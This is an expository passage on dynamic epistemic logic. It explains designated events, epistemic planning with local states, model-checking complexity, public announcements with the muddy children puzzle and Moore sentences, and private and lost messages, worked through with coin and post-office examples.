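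If E_d is empty, no designated event can make the clause fail, so [E,∅]φ is true at every world for every φ, even p ∧ ¬p, and ⟨E,∅⟩φ is always false. Baltag and colleagues accept this case, and their program *crash* behaves the same way. Work on planning usually excludes empty sets of designated events. Bolander and Andersen require at least one designated event, as does *DELPHIC* (2023), a more recent planning framework. The restriction is sensible because a planner who could choose an action with no designated events would count as achieving every goal by doing something that cannot happen.

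An event model can also be used without marking any events as designated. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic with ASP Updates* (2019), which combines event models with a form of logic programming, has an operator [E]φ that covers every event executable at w. This amounts to designating all of E, which would give the wrong answer for Ann's plan with the coin, where two of the four events are in the model only because Bob cannot exclude them.

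### One event, seen from outside

The definitions do not specify what a mark means, and the literature uses marks with at least three meanings. In the oldest, the modeller is an outside observer who knows everything about the situation and marks the one event that occurs. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) calls this the "god perspective".

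They find it too strong for modeling a person who watches others and works out what they believe. Such a person is often unsure of the facts, so van de Pol and her coauthors let the initial situation have several designated worlds. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* (2023) describes a set of designated events as the "real" events from an external observer's perspective. If a single occurrence needs several designated events, then evidently either the observer is not omniscient or the outcome is not yet fixed.

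### An outcome left open

When an action can turn out in more than one way, Baltag and Moss designate a set of events, one for each way it can turn out. They call an event model with such a set a program model, by analogy with computer programs that may make arbitrary choices as they run. For example, "Ann looks under the cup" has both *heads* and *tails* designated, while "Ann sees heads" has only *heads*.

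Programs can be combined. The union of two programs means "do one or the other", and Baltag and colleagues build it by placing the two event models side by side, with no arrows between them, and keeping all the marks. Something is true after every run of the union exactly when it is true after every run of each part:

[π ∪ ρ]φ is equivalent to [π]φ ∧ [ρ]φ.

*On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Aucher and Schwarzentruber, 2013) uses this equivalence to define union. Designating both e and f in E has the same effect as taking the union of (E,e) and (E,f), so, as de Haan and van de Pol note, having unions in the language amounts to allowing multi-pointed models.

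Even when a model leaves open which event happens, an agent may be able to tell which one did. In the union of Ann's look with skip, no arrow connects the two parts, so Bob can tell whether she looked. In the letter example, Bob has arrows between the events, so he cannot tell whether Anne read the letter. Both models can have the same number of designated events.

Programs can also run one after another. The designated events of the combined program are the pairs (e,f) in which e is designated in the first program and f in the second. The program "repeat π some finite number of times" is the union of infinitely many programs, one for each number of repetitions. Baltag and colleagues show that validity remains decidable with union and sequence, even when the language includes common knowledge. But if we add unrestricted repetition, no list of axioms and rules that a computer could generate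 yields exactly the valid formulas.

### What a planner cannot yet rule out

Bolander and Andersen use designated events to model an agent who is thinking ahead. Before lifting the cup, Ann knows that she will see heads or tails, but not which. Both events are designated because she has to prepare for both. She also knows that she will be able to tell them apart once she lifts the cup, so the model has no arrow for her between them.

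Now suppose a machine tosses the coin again under the closed cup. The event model has one event that makes p true and one that makes it false, each with precondition ⊤. Both are designated here too, but Ann has arrows between them because she will not see the result.

| Ann's arrows between two designated events | While she is planning | Once it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| None (she lifts the cup) | She cannot say which will occur | She can tell which occurred |
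| Both directions (the hidden toss) | She cannot say which will occur | She still cannot tell |

Bolander and Andersen call an agent's uncertainty plan-time when none of her arrows connect the designated events, and run-time when some do. The designated events and her arrows together can therefore represent both what she doesn't know and whether acting will settle it.

A set of designated events can also represent an agent's own undecided choice. In another of their examples, three logicians share a car, and one of them remembers at work that he has left its lights on. He can tell the first colleague, go and switch the lights off, or tell the second colleague. The first colleague cannot distinguish the last two actions, and the second colleague cannot distinguish the first two. One event model covers all three actions. He chooses an action by designating its event, or postpones the decision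 by designating all three.

Whether an agent can count on a result depends on who chooses among the designated events, which the marks do not record. If Ann chooses, she can bring about φ at w as long as ⟨E,E_d⟩φ is true there, but if a machine or an opponent chooses, she needs [E,E_d]φ. Planners who want a guarantee use the second, stricter test. In *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (2017), Bob considers the action "try-take", which has two designated events. The goal is false at one of the resulting designated worlds, so the action alone does not guarantee the goal.

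### Does the world settle which event occurs?

No world satisfies the preconditions of both *heads* and *tails* in Ann's look. Bolander and Andersen call an action globally deterministic if its preconditions are mutually exclusive, and a sensing action if they also cover every case and the action changes no facts. Ann's look meets all these conditions.

For a sensing action, the modeller can designate every event, and the world determines which one occurs. If w is the only designated world and *tails* cannot occur there, designating both *heads* and *tails* gives the same result as designating *heads* alone, namely one designated pair, (w, *heads*).

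When preconditions overlap, more than one event can be possible at the same world. *Stay* and *move* both require the marble to be in the basket, so the state of the room beforehand doesn't determine which of them occurs. If both are designated, a designated world where the marble is in the basket has two designated successors. In general, a designated world has as many designated successors as there are designated events executable at it.

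Secrets always involve this kind of overlap. When Ann peeks unobserved and sees heads, the event model contains the peek, with precondition p, and skip, with precondition ⊤, because Bob thinks that nothing is happening. Both events can occur at w. If the modeller designated both, the result would leave open whether Ann had peeked at all. Only the choice of mark makes it a model of a peek. (A speaker's choice between telling the truth and lying works the same way.)

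### When an action is applicable

An action (E,E_d) is applicable in (M,W_d) if, for every world w in W_d, some event e in E_d has a precondition that is true at w. With one designated world and one designated event, this means that the event is executable.

It is not enough for a designated world to satisfy the precondition of some event in the model. Suppose Ann has not yet looked, so w and v are both designated, and she considers the action with only *heads* designated. At v, *heads* cannot occur. *Tails* can, but it has no mark. The product contains two worlds:

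- (w,*heads*), which is designated;
- (v,*tails*), which is not, because *tails* is not.

Ann knows p at the only designated world, so K_a p is true in the result. The possibility of tails has dropped out of the designated set although no one excluded it, so the result appears to guarantee that Ann will find heads if she looks. If the coin had shown tails and v had been the only designated world, no designated world would have remained, and every formula would have counted as true.

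The action is not applicable under the definition because v has no executable designated event. If Ann also designates *tails*, the action becomes applicable. K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p is then true at both designated worlds, so she is certain to learn which side of the coin is up. But neither disjunct is true at both worlds, so she cannot be sure in advance which side it will be.

In terms of the event operators, an action is applicable exactly when ⟨E,E_d⟩⊤ is true at every designated world. An applicable action is certain to bring about φ if [E,E_d]φ is also true at each of these worlds. The second formula alone is not enough, because it is vacuously true at any world where none of the action's designated events can occur.

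Applicability can also depend on what an agent has done before. Bolander and Andersen describe an agent with a closed box that may be full or empty. The action of emptying it has two designated events: in one, the box is full and open and becomes empty, and in the other, it is already empty and nothing changes. At the start, the box is full and closed in one designated world. Neither event can occur there, so the action is not applicable. Opening the box first makes the action applicable, and the plan "open, then empty" is certain to work.

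Van de Pol and her coauthors use a weaker definition, under which an action is applicable if some designated event is executable at *some* designated world. Ann's action with only *heads* designated would pass this test. That is a mistake if Ann is planning, because she can't yet rule out the world where the coin shows tails. But the definition can be right for the situation they have in mind, in which an observer watches an action and then updates, because someone who has seen heads is entitled to drop the tails world.

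### The parcel at one of two post offices

Bolander's example of the father and the two post offices starts with two worlds, one where the present is at the first office and one where it is at the second. Both worlds are designated, and the father has arrows between them.

His attempt to pick up the present at a given office has two events, both designated:

- *Success* requires that he and the present are both at that office and that he does not already have it. Afterwards he has it and it is no longer at the office.
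- *Failure* requires that he is at that office and the present is not. It changes nothing.

He can tell the events apart, so he has no arrow between them. The plan is to try the first office, then the second, and then go home and wrap the present. Both worlds lead to exactly one designated world at each step:

| After this step | If the present began at the first office | If it began at the second office | Father's arrows between the two |
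|---|---|---|---|
| Start | It is at the first office | It is at the second office | yes |
| Go to the first office | It is at the first office | It is at the second office | yes |
| Try to pick it up | He has it | It is at the second office | no |
| Go to the second office | He has it | It is at the second office | no |
| Try to pick it up | He has it | He has it | no |
| Go home and wrap it | It is wrapped | It is wrapped | no |

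He learns nothing by travelling to the first office, so the arrows remain. The first attempt then pairs one world with *success* and the other with *failure*. Because he has no arrow between these events, the product has none between the resulting worlds, which means that he will know the outcome once he is at the counter. Both worlds remain designated because he cannot tell which outcome will occur while he is still at home with his plan.

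After the first attempt, "he knows whether the present is at the second office" is therefore true in the model, but neither "he knows it is there" nor "he knows it isn't there" is true in the model. After the second attempt, the two worlds agree on every fact and his only arrows go from each world to itself, so the worlds can be merged without changing the truth of any formula.

Bolander develops this model from a simpler one, in which a state is just a set of possible worlds. The simpler model yields the same plan, but it represents the father's state before and after the first attempt the same way, as a set of two worlds, although he is ignorant in one case and about to be informed in the other.

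Bolander shows that a common remedy in planning, fixing in advance which worlds an agent can tell apart, is also insufficient. Suppose the present is at the second office, and the father tries the first office and goes home again. Every fact is now as it was at the start, but he has learned where the present is. Because the product update recomputes the arrows at each step, they can represent him as ignorant before the trip and informed after it, which no fixed division of the worlds can do.

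A plain pick-up, with no *failure* event, could replace the second attempt in this plan only if the father continues to the second office only when the first attempt fails. Bolander says the replacement is possible because by then the father will know that the present is at the second office. But the row before the second attempt still has a designated world where he already has the present. A plain pick-up cannot occur in that world, so by Bolander's definition it is not applicable.

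That is a conditional plan, and it is better because if the first attempt succeeds, the father goes straight home and wraps the present, which takes four actions instead of six.

### Knowing that one can act

An omniscient observer of the parcel story would designate only the world that matches the present's true location. The father cannot plan from that model, because he doesn't know which world is the actual one. Bolander and Andersen formalize this difference with local states and local actions. A set of designated worlds or events is local for an agent if her arrows never lead out of it. Models with a single designated world or event are called global.

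The modeller obtains the father's local state from a global one by designating every world that the father's arrows reach from the actual world. When his arrows form an equivalence relation, φ is true in one of his local states exactly when K_father φ is true there. The model then represents the situation as he sees it. Bolander and Andersen also state that applying an agent's local action to her local state gives another of her local states, if the action is applicable. An agent can thus plan any number of steps ahead without using the observer's knowledge.

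The condition on arrows does not determine which events to designate, however. When Ann looks at the coin, her arrows run only from each event to itself, so the set containing just *heads* and the set containing both *heads* and *tails* are both local for her. The larger set fits her view while she is planning, and the smaller one fits once she has seen the coin. Following her arrows from *heads* never reaches *tails*, so the modeller has to designate both events from the start. If she forgets, the error shows up when applicability is checked.

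Local states also explain why the father needs an attempt rather than a plain pick-up at the first office. Suppose the present is there and he has arrived. A plain pick-up is then executable at the actual world, so an outside observer would count it as applicable. It isn't applicable in his local state, because the present is at the other office in one designated world, so he doesn't know that he can pick it up. The attempt is applicable at both worlds, so he knows that he can try.

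Bolander builds this into his definition of a policy, which assigns actions to situations. A policy for an agent must meet two conditions:

- It may prescribe an action only if the action is applicable in the agent's local state.
- It must prescribe the same action in any two situations where the agent's local state is the same.

The second condition rules out the instruction "if the present is at the first office, go there, and otherwise go to the second". The father's local state is the same in both cases, so he could not follow it.

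But the father could telephone an employee at the first office who knows whether the present is there. Bolander models a question about φ with three designated events, in which the person asked knows φ, knows ¬φ, or knows neither. The father can tell the answers "yes", "no" and "I don't know" apart, so the call removes his arrows between the two worlds. Each of the two situations then has its own local state, and the policy can send him to a different office in each.

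All this assumes that the father's arrows represent knowledge. If they represent belief, the worlds they lead to from the actual world may not include the actual world itself. The "designated" worlds are then just the ones he considers possible. Van de Pol and her coauthors, who allow false beliefs, say that how to represent such a fallible point of view is still an open question.

### The cost of checking a formula

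Model checking is the task of deciding whether a formula is true at a given world of a finite model. For formulas without event operators, the time this takes grows only polynomially with input size. With event operators, building the products one after another can take a long time, because each update with two events may double the number of worlds, and thirty such updates could turn two worlds into about two billion.

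Aucher and Schwarzentruber found an algorithm that avoids storing the products. It tracks one original world and one sequence of events at a time, and checks preconditions as needed. Its memory use grows only polynomially, so the problem is in the class PSPACE. They also proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in this class. Computer scientists expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case.

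The hardness proof uses open choices. It starts from the problem of evaluating statements of the form "for every truth value of x₁ there is a truth value of x₂ such that...", which is known to be PSPACE-complete. For each variable, a union π ∪ ρ offers two updates, one that makes the variable true and one that leaves it false. The operator [π ∪ ρ] expresses "for every truth value", and ⟨π ∪ ρ⟩ expresses "there is a truth value". All the preconditions in the proof are ⊤, so the hardness does not come from complicated preconditions.

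This left open whether the problem becomes easier without unions, when every model has a single mark and the arrows represent knowledge. Van de Pol and her coauthors showed that it does not. In their proof, the updated model contains a cluster of worlds for each combination of truth values, and the agents' arrows connect the clusters. A knowledge operator can then range over the alternatives, as the union did. But the proof uses a separate agent for each variable, so the number of agents grows with the number of variables.

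De Haan and van de Pol worked out what happens with few agents, again with arrows that represent knowledge:

| Agents | Designated events | Postconditions | Cost of model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | No | Polynomial time |
| One | One | Yes | Δ₂ᵖ-hard |
| One | Several allowed | With or without | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more | One or several | With or without | PSPACE-complete |

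The class Δ₂ᵖ in the second row contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could instantly check whether any propositional formula is satisfiable. A problem that is hard for this class is unlikely to have a polynomial-time method.

The case with one agent and one designated event is easy because the agent's knowledge depends only on the worlds linked to the designated world. The algorithm can merge any two of these worlds that agree on the facts. Updates without postconditions can then only remove worlds, so the model never grows. With several designated events, each course of events is still this easy to follow, but n successive choices between two events produce 2ⁿ courses, and whether the formula is true may depend on all of them.

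For one agent, allowing several designated events raises the complexity of model checking from polynomial time to PSPACE. For two agents, it doesn't change the worst case, because model checking is already as hard with a single designated event. De Haan and van de Pol prove that it is this hard even when there are only three basic statements and every event is a semi-private announcement, as when Ann looks under the cup while Bob watches. If every event is a public announcement, model checking takes only polynomial time.

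## Public announcements

Suppose someone who has seen the coin tells Ann and Bob out loud, "It's heads." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a public announcement as a communicative event in which all agents receive the same information and it is common knowledge among them that they do. An event model needs only one event to represent such an announcement.

### One event with a loop for everyone

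The event model for the public announcement of φ has three parts:

- a single event e, which is designated;
- the precondition pre(e) = φ;
- for every agent, an arrow from e to itself.

When E is this model, [φ!]ψ is short for [E,e]ψ and means "after the public announcement of φ, ψ is true". Similarly, ⟨φ!⟩ψ is short for the dual, ⟨E,e⟩ψ.

This model gives the same result as the world-deleting rule that Plaza introduced in *Logics of public communications* (1989). The worlds of the product are the pairs (u,e) where φ is true at u. Every agent has a loop at e, so the new arrows are the old arrows between surviving worlds. The facts carry over as in any product update. If we rename each (u,e) as u, we have Plaza's model.

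Plaza writes φ + ψ for ⟨φ!⟩ψ, which is true when φ is true and ψ is true in the reduced model. He treats the announcement of plain φ as coming from an omniscient speaker. If agent i is the speaker, the announced formula is K_i φ, because i must know φ to announce it, just as Ann must know p before she can say "heads".

### Three muddy children

In another version of the puzzle about dirty faces, all three children have muddy foreheads. Each can again see the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has a muddy forehead." He then asks every child who knows whether their own forehead is muddy to step forward. Nobody moves the first two times he asks. The third time, all three step forward.

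A world is a string of three letters, so mmc means that children 1 and 2 are muddy and child 3 is clean. There are eight worlds, and the actual one is mmm. Each child is unable to tell a world from the one that differs only in that child's own forehead. Let mᵢ stand for "child i is muddy" and Kwᵢ mᵢ for "child i knows whether mᵢ", that is, Kᵢ mᵢ ∨ Kᵢ ¬mᵢ. The formula for "no child knows" is then

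N = ¬Kw₁ m₁ ∧ ¬Kw₂ m₂ ∧ ¬Kw₃ m₃.

| Event | Formula announced | Worlds deleted | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father's statement | m₁ ∨ m₂ ∨ m₃ | ccc | 7 |
| First silence | N | mcc, cmc, ccm | 4 |
| Second silence | N | mmc, mcm, cmm | 1 |

After the father's statement, N is false at mcc, because child 1 sees two clean foreheads and the only alternative, ccc, is gone, so child 1 knows. The same reasoning applies to the other two worlds with one muddy child. Once the first silence has removed these three worlds, N becomes false at mmc, because child 1 no longer considers cmc possible. N is still true at mmm, since each child also considers a world with two muddy children possible. The second silence removes the worlds with two muddy children and leaves only mmm, where every child knows.

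The same formula deletes different worlds each time because its truth depends on which worlds are left. An announcement of φ ∧ ψ therefore cannot in general replace an announcement of φ followed by one of ψ. In the opening model no child knows whether they are muddy, so N is true at all eight worlds. If the father had said "at least one of you is muddy, and none of you knows whether you are", he would have deleted only ccc. A single announcement of φ ∧ [φ!]ψ has the same effect as the two in succession, and its formula follows the same pattern as the precondition for any two merged events.

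Before the father speaks, every child sees two muddy foreheads and knows that the others know that someone is muddy. But it is not common knowledge that someone is muddy, because at mmm child 1 considers cmm possible, at cmm child 2 considers ccm possible, and at ccm child 3 considers ccc possible, where nobody is muddy. The father's statement makes it common knowledge by removing ccc. Without the statement, no world would be eliminated, however long the children stood still.

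### Why a silence counts as an announcement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* treats the father's request and the children's failure to move as one public announcement of N. Because of the request, a child steps forward exactly when that child knows, so the event "nobody moves" can happen only where N is true and has N as its precondition. Everyone sees that nobody moves and sees the others seeing it, so each child's only arrow from this event is a loop. If the father had asked nothing, the children could have stood still at any world, and the precondition would have been ⊤.

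In the encyclopedia's version of the puzzle, only two children are muddy, and some children step forward at the second request. This announces ¬N, "some child knows", which deletes mmm from the four remaining worlds and keeps the three with two muddy children.

The argument also assumes that the children reason perfectly and take this for granted about one another. If child 1 were slow to reason, their failure to move might not mean that they lacked the information. Plaza explicitly assumes that an agent who says "I don't know" lacks the information, not the skill to work it out.

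The result also depends on whether the children respond together or in turn. In Plaza's version they speak in turn. Child 1 says "I don't know", child 2 says the same, and child 3 says "I know". Four of the original eight worlds fit this conversation, and child 3 is muddy in all of them. So at mmm child 3 can work out the answer after one round of speaking in turn, whereas children who respond together need two rounds of silence. Plaza represents simultaneous statements as one announcement of a conjunction and successive statements as successive announcements.

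Van Eijck's *Dynamic Epistemic Logics* analyses a cartoon with a similar structure. Three logicians enter a bar, and the bartender asks whether everyone wants beer. Each logician knows only their own wishes. The first says "I don't know", which deletes the four worlds where she doesn't want a beer, since in those she would have said no. The second says the same, which leaves two worlds, and the third can then answer yes or no.

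### Announcing a fact, and announcing ignorance

Publicly announcing a basic statement p makes it common knowledge, whatever the agents knew before. The announcement removes every world where p was false and doesn't change the facts, so p is true at every world of the new model, and therefore at the end of every chain of arrows.

This argument fails at the second step for a formula about knowledge. The formula was true at every surviving world before the announcement, but its truth may have depended on worlds that the announcement deleted. The best-known example is the Moore sentence p ∧ ¬K_a p, "the coin lies heads up and Ann doesn't know it". In the opening coin model, it is true at w, because Ann has an arrow to v, and false at v, because p is false there. Announcing it deletes v. Ann's only arrow from w now leads back to w, so she knows p and the announced sentence is now false.

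Nobody lied to Ann, and she made no mistake. The language has no past tense, so it cannot directly express that the sentence *was* true. This makes it awkward to formalize puzzles in which a character says "I didn't know originally, but now I do". The encyclopedia's formal solution to one such puzzle leaves out the first half of the remark.

Ann could not have made the announcement herself, because she would have to know p ∧ ¬K_a p, and then she would both know p and not know it. For the same reason, no announcement can bring her to know this sentence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this is the source of the paradox Frederic Fitch published in 1963, that if every truth could become known, there would be no unknown truths.

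### Successful formulas

A formula φ is successful if [φ!]φ is true at every world of every model, which means that φ is always true after it is truthfully announced. *The Secret of My Success* (van Ditmarsch and Kooi, 2006) describes successful formulas as those that always become common knowledge when announced. The two descriptions are equivalent for knowledge. The announcement keeps only the worlds where φ was true, and if φ is successful, it is still true at all of them, so it is common knowledge. Conversely, whatever is common knowledge is true.

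It is harder to tell from a formula's shape whether it is successful. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports from the same work that a formula is always successful if it is built from basic statements and their negations using only "and", "or", knowledge and common knowledge. Deleting worlds cannot make "Ann knows p" false, because it only leaves her with fewer worlds where p might fail. "Ann knows whether p" is successful for the same reason.

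Some formulas outside this group are also successful, such as ¬K_a p when the arrows represent knowledge. If Ann doesn't know p, she considers some world u possible where p is false. Her arrows from u reach the same worlds as her arrows from the actual world, so she doesn't know p at u either, and u remains after the announcement. She therefore still doesn't know p. Although p and ¬K_a p are each successful, their conjunction, the Moore sentence, is not.

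In the muddy children puzzle, N is also unsuccessful, since it is true just before the second silence and false just after. But at mmm it stays true after the first silence. The Moore sentence is always false after it is truthfully announced, and Holliday and Icard call such formulas self-refuting in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*. They show that in single-agent logics of knowledge and belief, all self-refutation comes from Moorean phenomena.

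With several agents, the ignorance can be less obvious. Plaza gives an abstract model with three worlds that fits the following story. Ann has looked at the coin. If it shows tails, Bob may have seen its reflection, and Ann can't tell whether he did. If it shows heads, there is no reflection to see. Suppose it shows heads and Ann says, "I know that you don't know how it landed." She could know this only if the coin shows heads. Bob infers that it does, so what she said is no longer true.

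### What the one-event model assumes

Plaza is open about how much he takes for granted. Speakers say only what they know, and no message arrives late, gets lost or changes on the way. Some of his other assumptions concern the Kripke model or the update rule, for example that everyone starts from the same model and that nobody forgets anything. The assumptions about the announcement itself correspond to particular parts of the event model:

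| Assumption | Where the event model encodes it | How to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| The announcement is true | The designated event has precondition φ | Designate an event that can occur where φ is false |
| Everyone receives it | Each agent's only arrow from the designated event is a loop | Point someone's arrow at another event, such as skip |
| Everyone accepts it | The event that the agents consider possible has precondition φ | Use a weaker precondition, such as "the speaker believes φ" |
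| All this is common knowledge | No chain of arrows leads to any other event | Add an event that someone thinks may be occurring, or thinks someone else may consider possible |

The last assumption does not follow from the others. Suppose Ann and Bob both hear "heads" and accept it, but Bob thinks Ann may have been too far away to hear. The modeller needs an event in which both hear, one in which only Bob hears, and skip. At the event in which both hear, Ann has only a loop, while Bob also has an arrow to the event in which only he hears. From that event, Ann's arrow leads to skip. Afterwards both know p, but Bob doesn't know that Ann knows it. Bob is in the same position as the drivers who had heard of the new traffic law.

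The precondition φ appears twice in the table because it both makes the announcement true and lets the hearers conclude that it was true. With a single event, the modeller cannot change one of these without the other. An event model for a successful lie needs a designated event that can occur where φ is false, and arrows from it to a different event with precondition φ. (Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's rule can handle false announcements that hearers accept because it deletes arrows instead of worlds.)

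A secret announcement also requires more than one event. In a one-event model, the only way to keep Bob from recognising the announcement is to remove his loop. He then has no arrows in the product, so he believes every formula, including p ∧ ¬p. For Bob to miss the announcement and keep his beliefs consistent, the model must contain another event that he believes is happening.

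## Private messages

The event Bob believes in is *skip*. Suppose someone whispers "it's heads" to Ann while Bob, across the table, notices nothing. Two events are enough:

- *message*, the designated event, has precondition p. Ann's only arrow from it is a loop, and Bob's only arrow from it leads to *skip*.
- *skip* has precondition ⊤, and both players have a loop there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recipient who travels unnoticed to a secure place, reads a coded message that only she can decode and then destroys it. It does not occur to Bob that there might be such a message, and because both players have only a loop at *skip*, he also takes it to be common knowledge that nothing is happening.

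### Three worlds for the coin

*Message* can occur only at w, while *skip* can occur at both w and v, so the product has three worlds:

| World | Coin | Ann's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w,*message*), actual | heads | itself | (w,*skip*) and (v,*skip*) |
| (w,*skip*) | heads | (w,*skip*) and (v,*skip*) | (w,*skip*) and (v,*skip*) |
| (v,*skip*) | tails | (w,*skip*) and (v,*skip*) | (w,*skip*) and (v,*skip*) |

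Ann now knows p. The lower two rows are an exact copy of the opening model, and no arrow leads out of the copy. Bob's arrows from the actual world lead to the copies of exactly the worlds they reached from w, so he believes exactly the formulas he believed before.

The Action-Knowledge Axiom gives the same result. Since Bob's only arrow from *message* leads to *skip*, [E,*message*]B_b φ is equivalent to p → B_b [E,*skip*]φ. In this model [E,*skip*]φ is equivalent to φ, so the formula reduces to p → B_b φ.

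In the opening model, Bob knew that Ann didn't know how the coin had landed. After the whisper she does know, but Bob still believes she doesn't. Ann is aware of his mistake, so K_a B_b ¬K_a p is true at the actual world.

Baltag (2002), in *A Logic for Suspicious Players*, describes this kind of learning as truthful, conscious and introspective. The message is true, and Ann knows what she is learning and that nothing else is happening meanwhile. She may already know p, but a modeller can rule this out by strengthening the precondition to p ∧ ¬K_a p.

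### Whispering to both

Now someone whispers p to Bob as well, and this time Ann notices nothing. The event model is the same with the roles exchanged. Two of the three worlds satisfy p, so the new *message* contributes two worlds and the new *skip* contributes three. The five worlds are easiest to follow by who has heard a whisper in each:

| World | Who has heard | Coin | Ann's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
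|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, actual | both | heads | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Ann only | heads | 2 | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | Bob only | heads | 4 and 5 | 3 |
| 4 | nobody | heads | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 |
| 5 | nobody | tails | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 |

At world 1, Ann considers only world 2 possible, where the coin lies heads up, so she believes p. From world 2, Bob's arrows lead to a heads world and a tails world, so Ann also believes that Bob doesn't believe p. By the same reasoning through world 3, Bob believes p and believes that Ann doesn't. Each thinks that only they know the secret, and neither considers the actual world possible.

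A single public announcement of p would have left one world and made p common knowledge. After the private messages, everyone also believes p, but it is not common knowledge, because an arrow of Ann's followed by one of Bob's leads from world 1 to world 5, where the coin shows tails. Ann and Bob are each sure of something false about the other, whereas the drivers who had heard of the new traffic law were only unsure about one another.

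Private messages also make models grow. In *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs*, Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale (2026) start from the same two-world model and repeatedly send the same private message to one agent. At every stage, p is false in exactly one world, so each repetition turns N worlds into 2N − 1. The number of worlds grows from 2 to 3, 5 and 9, and exceeds a thousand after the tenth message.

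After a second whisper to Ann, only three of the five worlds can be reached from the actual one, and they have the same arrows as the three that the first whisper produced, so telling her twice has the same effect as telling her once. To remove the unreachable worlds, Schlögl and colleagues define a "pointed update", which keeps only the pairs that a chain of arrows reaches from the actual pair. It would not shrink the model for whispers to both players, where all five worlds are reachable.

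### Why the arrows must run one way

In the event model for the whisper, Bob has an arrow from *message* to *skip*, none back, and no loop at *message*. His arrows are therefore not an equivalence relation, and no event model in which they are could have deceived him. This follows from a theorem about the product update, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Action Model Closure Theorem. For any agent a, and any M and E whose product has at least one world:

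- If a's arrows are reflexive in both M and E, they are reflexive in M⊗E.
- If they are transitive in both, they are transitive in M⊗E.
- If they are Euclidean in both, they are Euclidean in M⊗E.

The proofs treat worlds and events separately. For the Euclidean property, suppose that a has arrows from (u,f) to (t,g) and to (s,h). Then she has arrows in M from u to t and to s, so she also has one from t to s. Likewise, she has an arrow in E from g to h. The product therefore has an arrow from (t,g) to (s,h). Preconditions do not affect the proofs, because each of the three properties requires arrows only between pairs that are already in the product. Seriality is not one of these properties, and an update can destroy it.

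A relation that is both reflexive and Euclidean is an equivalence relation, so the theorem also yields the earlier result for knowledge. If every agent's arrows form an equivalence relation in both M and E, every world of the product has a loop for every agent. Whatever an agent believes at a world is then true at that world, and this remains so after any number of such updates.

Suppose the modeller treats the whisper this way and gives Bob all four arrows between *message* and *skip*. The product has the same three worlds, but Bob's arrows now connect all of them, including the one where Ann knows p. He no longer believes that she is ignorant. He wonders whether she knows, so the model now represents a message that Bob suspects instead of a secret one.

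Bob's arrows in the proper model are transitive and Euclidean, but not reflexive, because they all end at *skip*, which has a loop. By the theorem, he remains introspective about what he believes and what he doesn't. The theorem applies to each agent separately, so Ann's arrows, which are an equivalence relation in both models, remain one in the product. K_a is therefore still the right operator for her, while Bob now needs B_b.

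Once the actual world has lost its loop for Bob, no later event can make him consider that world possible again, because the product has an arrow from a pair to itself only if the old world had a loop. At best he can come to consider possible another world that resembles it. If Ann announces to everyone that she knows how the coin landed, the announcement eliminates every world he considers possible, and his beliefs become inconsistent.

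### Telling a group

Carol (c) now joins Ann and Bob at the table, and none of the three knows whether the coin is heads or tails. While Carol is outside, someone tells Ann and Bob together that it's heads. The events are still *message* and *skip*. Ann and Bob each have a loop at *message*, and Carol's only arrow from it leads to *skip*.

The same construction works for any group. Each member has a loop at *message*, and everyone else has a single arrow from *message* to *skip*. If the group contains only Ann, the result is the private message to Ann. If it contains everyone, no arrow leads from *message* to *skip*, so the event is in effect a public announcement.

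For the coin, the product again has three worlds. Ann's and Bob's only arrows from the actual world lead back to it, so p is common knowledge between them, while Carol still believes that nobody knows. After the two separate whispers, Ann and Bob had also both learned p, but each believed that the other did not know it. The difference comes from the arrows that represent how Ann sees the telling of Bob and how Bob sees the telling of Ann.

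Baltag and colleagues work this out for the three children in their example. C is asleep while A and B, the two dirty ones, tell each other that neither knows whether they are dirty. The resulting model has twelve worlds, made up of the five that survived the public version and the seven old ones, which are needed to represent C's beliefs because she slept through the exchange. A and B now have common knowledge that both of them are dirty, while C still believes that neither of them knows. Baltag and colleagues first write that C "knows" this, then correct it to "believes".

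When the speaker is a member of the group, the precondition has to mention what the speaker believes, as it does for public statements. For a secret message from a to b, who trust each other, Baltag uses the precondition B_a φ.

### Messages that may get lost

So far the insiders have known who received the message, but a sender often doesn't. Baltag models a secure but unreliable channel by adding one event, which makes three: *arrives*, *lost* and *skip*. The sender cannot tell *arrives* from *lost*, so the sender has arrows between them in both directions and a loop at each. The recipient has a loop at *arrives*, but the recipient's only arrow from *lost* leads to *skip*, because a recipient doesn't notice that a message was lost. An outsider's arrows from *arrives* and *lost* both lead to *skip*.

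An example from Aucher and Schwarzentruber leaves out the extra event, and the omission matters. Before Waterloo, the Duke of Wellington writes to Marshal Blücher that he wants to attack at dawn, and Blücher receives the letter. In their event model, Wellington's only arrow from the event where Blücher receives the letter leads to *skip*. Afterwards Blücher knows of the plan, but Wellington doesn't know that he does. Blücher replies that he knows, and the reply reaches Wellington. According to the example, Wellington then knows that Blücher knows, but Blücher doesn't know that the reply has arrived.

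If Wellington's only arrow leads to *skip*, he becomes certain that Blücher has heard nothing, even though he has just sent him a letter. This also causes a problem when Blücher replies. The reply's precondition is that Blücher believes in the attack, which is false at the one world Wellington considers possible, so the update leaves Wellington without arrows. "Wellington believes that Blücher knows" is then true, but only because Wellington now believes everything.

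With *lost* in the model, Wellington is merely unsure whether his letter arrived, and the reply settles the question. If replies can get lost too, Blücher is unsure whether his reply arrived. Each further letter that arrives resolves the recipient's doubt about his previous letter but leaves the sender unsure whether the new one arrived, so no number of letters makes the plan common knowledge.

### Outsiders who suspect something

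Back at the table with only Ann and Bob, suppose that someone whispers p to Ann and Bob thinks he may have heard something. Ann, for her part, is confident that he noticed nothing. Baltag and colleagues give the pattern for this in their scenario of the child who pretends to sleep. It adds two events to the private message, *suspected message* and *false alarm*:

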